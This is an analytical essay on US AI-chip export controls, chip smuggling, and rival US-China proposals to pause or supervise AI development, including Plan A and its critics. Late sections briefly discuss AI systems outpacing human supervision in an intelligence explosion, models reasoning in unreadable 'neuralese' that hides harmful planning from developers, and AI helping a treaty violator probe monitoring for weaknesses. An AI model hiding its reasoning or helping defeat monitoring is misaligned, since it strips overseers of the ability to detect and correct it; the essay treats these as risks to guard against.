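In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If Nvidia had divided an H100 into four, each part would have had a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit of 4,800, but would still have needed a licence because its density would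 have been the same as the whole chip's.

The table applies both rules to five chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
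| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule. The lowest limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was less than 2 per cent below the first threshold, and its density was about 10 per cent below the second. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so it was poor for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and it kept the full link speed because BIS no longer limited that. Inference depends heavily on memory, so the H20 was good for running models. The limits were written mainly with training in mind and did not account for inference, which was becoming more important.

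The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept extending the controls. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese companies obtain chips through other countries. The 2023 rule therefore required licences for 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. A "foreign direct product" rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology, such as chips from a Taiwanese factory.

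### How many chips were smuggled

Known cases give a minimum for the scale of chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The total is at least $800 million, enough to buy about 27,000 H100s at $30,000 each. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew the trade that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months.

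Estimates of the total must also allow for unreported cases. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. More than half of that figure goes beyond the publicly alleged cases, which helps explain the estimate's wide range.

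Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took about 3 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold. That much smuggling matters little if the controls are meant to give the United States a lead over China, but it is a serious problem if they are meant to keep China below a fixed capability.

### The effect on Chinese compute

Nvidia's statements to investors provide a rough test of the first two rules. In November 2023 the company said that China and other affected countries had consistently made up 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. The A800 and H800 were on sale throughout that period, so the 2022 rule had apparently done little to reduce these sales. After the 2023 rule stopped sales of both chips, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter that ended in January 2024. This is good evidence that a well-designed limit can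 sharply reduce legal sales. However, the fall overstates the effect on China's access to compute, because Nvidia's accounts record smuggled chips as sales to other countries, and Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad.

The effect since 2025 is harder to isolate because the Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying American chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers will have 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025. A smaller foreign share could mean that China has less compute, makes more of its own chips, or both.

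American compute was about seven times Chinese compute in Epoch AI's count of sales since 2022, but nobody knows what the ratio would have been without the controls, because America's richer technology companies would have bought more chips anyway. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology policy, projects future compute under two policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. The other policy ends H200 sales and strictly enforces controls on smuggling and unregulated rental. The table shows how many times larger American compute would be than all the compute available to Chinese companies.

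| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The scenario figures for 2030 depend heavily on how fast Chinese chip production is assumed to grow. With strict enforcement, the difference between slow and quick growth is larger than the difference between the two policies in 2027. So in the long run, controls on chips are only as effective as controls on the equipment for making them.

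### Chips compared with equipment

Equipment controls restrict chipmaking machines, which are much larger and rarer than chips. In the earlier example, a single lithography machine could pattern enough wafers for 2.4 million AI chips a year, several times Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Smugglers can move chips through a chain of small resellers, but a lithography machine needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it.

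The disadvantage of controls on chipmaking machines is that they work more slowly than controls on chips. A company that cannot buy AI chips is affected within months, but a factory can stockpile machines before a rule takes effect and go on using its old ones for years. The controls also leave many older machines on sale. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The United States also depends more on its allies for these controls, since ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron, another large supplier, is Japanese.

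Contract factories, which use the equipment to make the chips, can be deceived about who their customers are. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, ordered through intermediaries. This happened at the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that any advanced logic chip falls under the controls unless the factory can show otherwise. Inspectors enforcing a production cap would face the same kind of deception.

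### Policy reversals

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, the closest any government has come to rationing AI chips by country. The rule set no limit on chips for the United States and 18 allies, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused them. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to double that by making security commitments to the United States. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

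Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Several more changes followed.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration stops H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again, and in August agrees to take 15 per cent of the revenue |
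| September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| March 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws a draft licensing rule for all countries |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of AI chips by Chinese companies and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

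The H20 ban lasted three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objects that the 15 per cent levy did nothing for security and mixed it up with trade policy. The objection is persuasive, because giving the government a share of the price does not make a chip less dangerous.

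The H200 decision was a larger concession, since that chip has more than six times the H20's processing performance. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists its conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, and the US government would collect 25 per cent. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, that is about as much compute as China had acquired in the previous three years.

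Few of these chips arrived, at least at first, and for some months it was mainly the Chinese government that kept American chips out of the country. It reportedly intended to approve purchases only in exceptional cases, and by 15 May 2026 none of the ten approved buyers had received an H200, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip under its licences.

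### The draft rule of March 2026

The draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March came closer than any other American proposal to combining a limit on supply with checks on use. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report, describes the terms:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer installed software to stop them from joining a larger cluster.
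- Buyers of up to 100,000 would need assurances from their government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 might also have to admit American export control officials.
- For anything larger, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

This makes sense for a regulator because the checks become stricter as the cluster becomes more dangerous. Saif Khan, a former Biden official quoted in the report, thought it could help against smuggling, but he worried that the government would use the broad licensing powers to bargain with allies. The investment requirement supports his concern, since spending money on a data centre in Texas doesn't help regulators check what a data centre in Asia is doing.

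The draft went to other agencies for review in late February, and the department withdrew it on 13 March. A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported at the time that officials were still working on new rules. Those rules came in November and did not include the draft's tiers.

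### Controlling remote use

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, which would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, so the limit does not affect ordinary business customers. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

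BIS now regulates what happens to a chip after delivery. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need permission to change who uses chips it installed long ago. Enforcement depends mainly on paperwork. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat missing information as a warning sign.

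The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This exception will be difficult to police because a customer list shows who rents the chips, but not whether they are ranking videos or training a language model. To catch a customer that lies, BIS would need the kind of use verification that is still largely at the prototype stage.

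### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act had not passed by then, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law.

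Industry resisted it on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, but shortly before Scott's decision it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its tracking software, which the US government could use for audits. This makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, although software that works with cooperative customers may not withstand a determined smuggler.

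The act would let the Commerce Department choose location signals, inspections or other mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version mentions "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but random timing also matters in Shavit's protocol because owners could prepare for predictable checks. If the act becomes law in December 2026 with that deadline unchanged, tracking, which would show where a chip is but not what it is computing, may not be compulsory until the end of 2027.

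The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. The original bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but congressional negotiators softened it to require permission instead.

### Are supply restrictions hard to evade?

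The record of export controls seems to contradict the claim that simple supply restrictions are hard to evade. Within about four years, companies had designed chips to fit the limits, smuggled restricted ones, ordered dies through intermediaries and rented compute abroad. BIS responded to each with a longer and more complicated rule. The restriction was initially based on two numbers for each chip, and it now requires exporters to investigate who owns the customers of foreign data centres.

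Much of this would not apply to a worldwide production limit. Smuggling and foreign rental are possible because factories keep making chips for everyone else. If production stopped, smugglers could move existing chips but could not add to the total. Chip redesign and deception at the factory would remain problems. A production limit also needs a definition of an AI chip, and the H20 shows how precisely a designer can aim below a numerical limit. Regulators took a year to close the gap that the A800 and H800 exploited. They took about a year and a half to ban the H20, and that ban lasted three months.

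The record on political durability is more discouraging. Nvidia lost only part of its market to the controls, yet it campaigned hard against them. In 2025 it led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, from that year's defence bill. A production halt would end the whole industry's sales of AI chips in every country. Foreign governments can also apply pressure. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* attributes the softer American policy after 2025 to China's effective retaliation in the trade war. BIS suspended its extended blacklist soon after the two countries agreed a truce. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) says the extended blacklist is due to return on 10 November 2026.

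The Korea Times reports that the restrictions of October 2022 are still largely in place, after four years and a change of president. The most contested decisions concerned chips close to the limit and countries other than China. Policy tightened again in November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections and a scandal broke over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying compute to Chinese customers. If Congress now writes some of the limits into law, they will be harder for the next president to reverse.

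Even a short lapse in chip restrictions can have lasting effects, because chips made or sold during it keep working after the restrictions return. At the output assumed earlier, lifting a production halt for three months would increase the stock of chips by a fifth. A lapse in use verification is easier to repair in one respect, since inspectors can return to the same chips, but they cannot undo a training run that finished during the lapse.

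### Chip trade as leverage

Some advocates see the controls as a way to obtain an agreement on AI. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to "throttle" trade so that China prefers a deal that binds both countries.

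Rhodium Group's scenarios indicate how strong the threat might be. In 2027, China's compute relative to the United States would be about 60 per cent as high under strict enforcement as under the transactional policy. In 2030 it would be about 30 per cent as high if Chinese production grew slowly, and about 60 per cent if it grew quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up that growth. If they are right, strict enforcement would weaken American leverage. China's reluctance to buy the H200 also suggests that access to American chips is a less attractive reward than American officials assumed.

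This kind of threat works only if the other side believes the United States would carry it out and would stop once there was a deal. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 weaken both beliefs. The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025) describes how export controls became negotiable in ordinary trade talks, and Sullivan objected that they should not be negotiable at all. The AI Overwatch Act would make a refusal to sell Blackwell chips more credible, but it would also make it harder for a president to offer the chips in return for an agreement.

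Chip trade could also reduce how much inspection an agreement needs, because a state that cheated would have more to lose. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement worth 20 required an 88 per cent chance of detection, but the inspected state could safely allow only 60 per cent. If access to chips raised the agreement's value to 30, a 50 per cent chance would be enough, so the two sides could reach a deal.

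But the same chips could also make cheating easier. If they raised the chance of cheating successfully in secret in each period from 20 to 30 per cent, the required chance of detection would rise to about 90 per cent, slightly higher than without the trade. Renting China capacity in monitored data centres outside the country would avoid much of this problem. Chinese companies would get the computing power, and the United States could cut off their access on the day it discovered a violation, whereas chips it had sold would keep working in China.

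## A full stop or monitored development

People who want the United States and China to limit AI together disagree about how much development should continue. Some want a full stop, in which nobody trains more capable models until researchers know how to make them safe. Others want development to continue slowly under joint monitoring. The choice determines how much inspectors must verify and whether the world's stock of AI chips grows or shrinks while the agreement lasts.

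Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They worry especially about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors faster than anyone can supervise. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

### The argument that stopping is simpler

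Supporters of a full stop argue that governments would have to gather AI chips at sites they can inspect whether they forbid frontier training or supervise it. This would be very expensive and would anger powerful companies, so it would happen only if leaders took the danger seriously. Such leaders might also accept a full stop, even though one seems hopeless today.

Supporters also say a fair comparison sets a full stop against supervised development that works, not against rules that merely look like supervision. Supervised development would require regulators to decide which training runs are safe, or at least safer than others, while a ban on all large training runs requires no such decisions. Companies would lobby the regulators, and officials who knew little about AI might hand out permits as favours.

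"Everyone stop" is also easier to coordinate on, because it has one obvious meaning. Governments that agree to go slowly must still settle how slowly, who decides and on what evidence. SIPRI's conclusion that total bans on weapons are easier to verify than numerical limits supports this part of the argument.

A full stop would also end the commercial race. A company whose competitor is about to release a better model has strong reasons to interpret ambiguous safety tests favourably. Monitored development could remove that pressure, but only if a trusted outsider controlled the chips and decided when the next training run could start.

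Supervised development that works may be no more likely than a full stop, which may itself be very unlikely. Some supporters of a stop would still prefer supervised development to the current race, partly because gathering the chips would make a later stop easier.

The argument is less convincing about verification. Most proposals for a stop let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would still have to distinguish inference from training. If the stop also covers research into better algorithms, someone has to decide which research counts. The table shows how the inspectors' task grows as the rules permit more.

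| Rule | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|
| All AI chips off | The chips are present and idle |
| Existing models only | No chip is training a model |
| Training up to a limit | How much compute each run uses |
| Approved training above the limit | How much compute each run uses, and whether the model will be safe |

A power meter is enough to check compliance with the first rule. Inspectors need methods that are still mostly prototypes to check the second and third. The last also requires a scientific judgement that perhaps no one can make yet. Scher and colleagues reject proposals to license frontier development because regulators know no more than developers about how to align very advanced AI.

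### Would a stop last?

Critics of a full stop expect governments to continue their own projects, openly or secretly, after a ban on private research. Some point to the age of national leaders, who may hope that superintelligence would bring medical advances in time to save their lives. Such a leader might accept a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe that most citizens would refuse.

This is speculation about motives. Many politicians regard radical life extension as science fiction, and most have younger relatives whose lives they would also be risking. A government willing to violate a full stop might also violate limits on the pace of development. But supervised development would give each government a legal project of its own, which would reduce the temptation to start a secret one.

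Critics also warn that a stop could end abruptly. A new government could oppose it after an election or a leader's death, the balance of power could shift, or better algorithms could make hidden data centres harder to rule out. Developers might then pass through the most dangerous stage as quickly as they would have without the stop. Under supervised development, researchers would spend the same years studying more capable systems and using them for safety work.

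This objection depends on what researchers can learn without frontier models. If alignment research needs those models, a stop mostly postpones the danger. If it depends more on theory, or on slow changes in public understanding, a stop could be just as useful. Supporters of a stop add that supervision can fail too, and that developers would then be closer to superintelligence than if a stop had ended. Some critics therefore favour a short stop to prepare for supervised development.

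### Stopping training without stopping chip production

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for something close to a full stop. It would hold AI near its present level until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier. They therefore want every country to join, and expect that the two powers could persuade nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

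The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It sets these limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Even this agreement requires some judgement, since officials would have to decide whether to approve each run between the two limits.

Clusters larger than sixteen H100s would have to be in monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most small businesses. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first. As engineers developed tamper-resistant functions for the chips, owners could do more kinds of permitted work with fewer inspections.

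If inspectors could not yet verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This fallback lets governments sign an agreement before verification technology is ready. But a government that expelled the inspectors could switch the chips back on within days, so the fallback makes cheating easier to detect without adding much to breakout time.

The draft lets chip production continue under monitoring and a possible cap, because it is meant to preserve today's uses of AI. Chips last only a few years, so a permanent halt in production would eventually end those uses. But continued production also shortens the breakout time. The next table covers a scenario in which China withdraws after five years and uses all its chips for one training run. China starts with about 4 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the present world stock, and the calculation uses the same useful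 speed per chip as before.

| Policy during the five years | China's stock (million H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, 10% of chips retired a year | 2.4 | 12 days | 3.4 years |
| Cap at replacement level | 4 | 7 days | 2 years |
| No limit, 2.5-fold growth a year | 390 | 2 hours | 7 days |

These times are underestimates, because no country could connect all its chips so efficiently. The comparison between policies is more reliable. A cap provides about 40 per cent less warning time than a halt, but either is far better than unlimited production. If 10^27 FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, neither policy gives other countries long to respond, because the old chips are already enough to train one.

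The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its ban on some algorithmic research. Compliance with this ban is much harder to check than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### Plan A: more chips, slower software

The AI Futures Project proposes supervised development in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to an interview with him, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

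Under Plan A, as the blogger hardlyworking1 describes it in *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably by letting chips run only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency, which requires companies to publish their algorithms but lets them keep their model weights secret. A joint body decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use and gradually raises the permitted level of capability.

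The plan lets hardware grow quickly while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes the growth rates from one of the plan's supplements. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with about 2.5-fold a year in recent years. From 2034 to 2040, it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (about 1.3-fold to twofold) a year. Total compute increases roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040.

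The AI Futures Project prefers hardware growth partly because secret projects can copy algorithms but not chips. More compute also lets developers make models more capable while keeping methods that people can monitor, such as reasoning in readable text. A member of the project told a reader that requiring companies to publish their discoveries is meant to discourage them from investing in new algorithms.

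Another reader thought that regulating software could slow progress by at most half and expected governments to be much better at controlling chips, factories and lithography machines. The reader imagined an Indian company whose new training method makes its model slightly more capable. American regulators, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take months to investigate. By then, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. To reverse its spread, a busy president has to convince other leaders that he would go to war over a rise in one test score. The problem in this invented example is realistic because algorithms improve in many small steps, and each one may look too minor to justify a confrontation.

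According to a comment under the announcement, one of Plan A's authors has since conceded on a podcast that transparency alone would not slow algorithmic progress enough, and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Plan A would therefore depend on the kind of judgement that supporters of a full stop want to avoid.

Verification is another difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan requires declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. By his account, the project admits in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist, and that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also disputes that the two countries would not need to trust each other, because they would have to trust the initial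 declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

Scher and colleagues' draft has some of the same problems, but under it owners can switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. Plan A could use the same fallback during its opening pause. The fallback would be much harder to use later, when most of the economy would depend on the chips.

### The danger of a larger stock of chips

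Forethought compares the chips that accumulate under Plan A to dry tinder. The agreement might prevent an intelligence explosion for years, but if it collapsed, the explosion would be much faster than if there had been no agreement. The critique uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. For a stock that has grown by a factor of C:

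speed-up = 5^(log10 C)

By 2033, C is about 100, so the speed-up is 5^2, or 25. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. By 2040, C is about 10,000 and the speed-up is 5^4, or 625, so the same explosion would take about 14 hours.

These results are sensitive to the assumed fivefold gain, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion from which to measure it. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take with smaller gains.

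| Speed-up from ten times the compute | 2033 (100 times the compute) | 2040 (10,000 times the compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13 weeks | 23 days |
| 3-fold | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5-fold | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

Even with a twofold gain, governments would have weeks to respond in 2040 instead of a year. Halting chip production would give them more time. With 10 per cent of chips retiring each year and a fivefold gain, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about 15 months after a three-year halt and 25 months after a ten-year halt. Better algorithms could still shorten these times.

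The stock of banned algorithms would add to the danger. Companies would have published these methods before the joint body prohibited them, so a government that broke the agreement could start using them immediately. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. A government that feared a rival might attempt one within a week would have a reason to try first, so these algorithms could also help cause the agreement to collapse.

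How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. Let d be the risk of catastrophe with no agreement, h the risk if the agreement holds and b the risk if it collapses. The agreement reduces the overall risk if:

chance of collapse < (d − h) ÷ (b − h)

If d is 10 per cent, h is 2 per cent and b is 40 per cent, the agreement is worthwhile only when its chance of collapse is below 21 per cent. If d is 90 per cent, h is 10 per cent and b is 99 per cent, it is worthwhile up to a 90 per cent chance of collapse. These numbers are invented, but they show why pessimists can support an unstable version of Plan A that would look reckless to someone who thinks the present course is fairly safe.

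### Threatening to destroy the chips

Plan A proposes to address the stockpile problem through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese attack, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it could stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres. Both host countries would need new power stations for the data centres, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges for Mongolia.

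Forethought doubts that China would detect a violation in time. This is again the problem of breakout time, because China would have to detect the violation, prove it and respond in less than two weeks in 2033 and perhaps less than a day in 2040. The violator could also copy its model weights and research to another site before the attack. Millions of expert-level AI systems might help it look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Forethought suggests that developers everywhere train their systems to refuse such work.

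A quick attack could also fail if the violator had secretly disabled the shutdown function or sent troops to defend the sites. The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power has enough compute. If Europe placed some data centres within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country alone could stop Europe, and China and Europe could cooperate against the United States.

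Forethought mainly doubts that China would choose to attack. Nuclear deterrence discourages a first attack because the victim would strike back, whereas Plan A requires China to be willing to attack first, even though the United States would probably destroy Chinese data centres in return. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By the 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

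The attack might not even improve China's position. Under the plan, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to its share before the agreement, which was 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. If the two countries destroyed each other's unprotected chips, America's advantage would therefore grow from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

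Before resorting to bombing, China could withhold the messages for a few days while it demanded an explanation, and resume them if the alarm was false. That threat is more credible than bombing because it would do less damage and could be reversed. But the threat works only if the shutdown function works, and the United States would presumably retaliate by stopping China's chips.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide to attack without human approval, to avoid political hesitation. That would make the threat more credible but mistakes more damaging. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent each year, an automatic system would have about a 10 per cent chance of wrongly destroying the data centres within a decade.

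### Pausing hardware first

Forethought tentatively prefers the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and then let software improve slowly. The stock of chips would not grow, so a collapse would be less dangerous and each side would have less reason to fear a sudden attempt by the other. Forethought's deciding reason is that governments could add chips later if software proved too hard to control, but would struggle to remove chips worth trillions of dollars.

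Forethought concedes that better software is probably a more dangerous way to make AI more capable. Today's large models often reason in words that people can read. Efficient successors might instead reason in "neuralese", long series of numbers that people can't understand. Developers would then lose one of their best ways of noticing that a model was planning something harmful. Forethought argues that developers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and that under Plan A they could do so with help from more capable AI whose reasoning people can read.

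Software progress would also help secret projects, because a spy can steal an algorithm more easily than a data centre. Forethought suggests improving security and developing algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. Legal projects could also design their software and chips together, so that the software would run badly on other hardware. None of these measures would give complete protection, and the last would be difficult if governments had stopped chip production.

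The AI Futures Project has accepted part of the criticism. In suggestions for further research published with *Plan A*, the team says a version limiting compute instead of algorithms could address the stockpile problem and would be easier to enforce. But a team member told a reader of the project's announcement that progress should still come mostly from hardware if the agreement is reversible and backed by the threat to destroy chips. The team's preference therefore depends on whether that threat is credible, and Forethought's doubts are most persuasive on this point.

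In the same discussion, a reader asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not instead destroy much of the existing chip stock, along with the factories and lithography machines. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement. A member of the team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better.

The team member's main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI. The reader answered that the secret project's chips would wear out after about five years and that any robot army it built would be easy to notice. This is reassuring about a slow military build-up, but less so about a model that can do serious damage without robots. The team member's project also argued that society would gain less from the delay if it could not use more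 capable AI for research in the meantime.

Stopping AI development would not by itself prevent a stockpile of chips. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a full stop called Plan S, which the team says might be better than Plan A. One reader criticised Plan S because it apparently lets chip factories expand and chip designers improve their products. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, close to the increase in Plan A by 2040. Growth on that scale is unlikely, because demand would probably fall after a ban on frontier training. Even so, supporters of a stop on training would need to limit chip production too if they want the end of the stop to be less dangerous than the present race. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow such a limit.

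### Who controls the compute

An agreement that lets governments decide who may use AI chips also gives them power over everyone who needs AI. Critics of Plan A have called it a global panopticon, a society where the authorities can watch everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers the critics of Plan A. He is not neutral, since he says in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into the plan. He expects the chip industry to move from about the 50th percentile of regulatory strictness among US industries to the 95th, a guess that combines his own estimate with those of a chip expert and an AI model. He argues that inspecting a few large companies more strictly does not amount to surveillance of the public.

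Alexander adds that governments already impose similar rules without much protest. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers, check their customers' physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those rules were conditions for selling certain chips to China. Plan A would also regulate American companies at home, and would eventually let either government halt any chip in the system.

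More broadly, he argues that leaving AI unregulated would not keep power dispersed. One company might win the race and dominate the economy, or its government might take over the company. Plan A is meant to prevent this by sharing algorithms and compute widely. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Other institutions, including legislatures, would have years to adapt.

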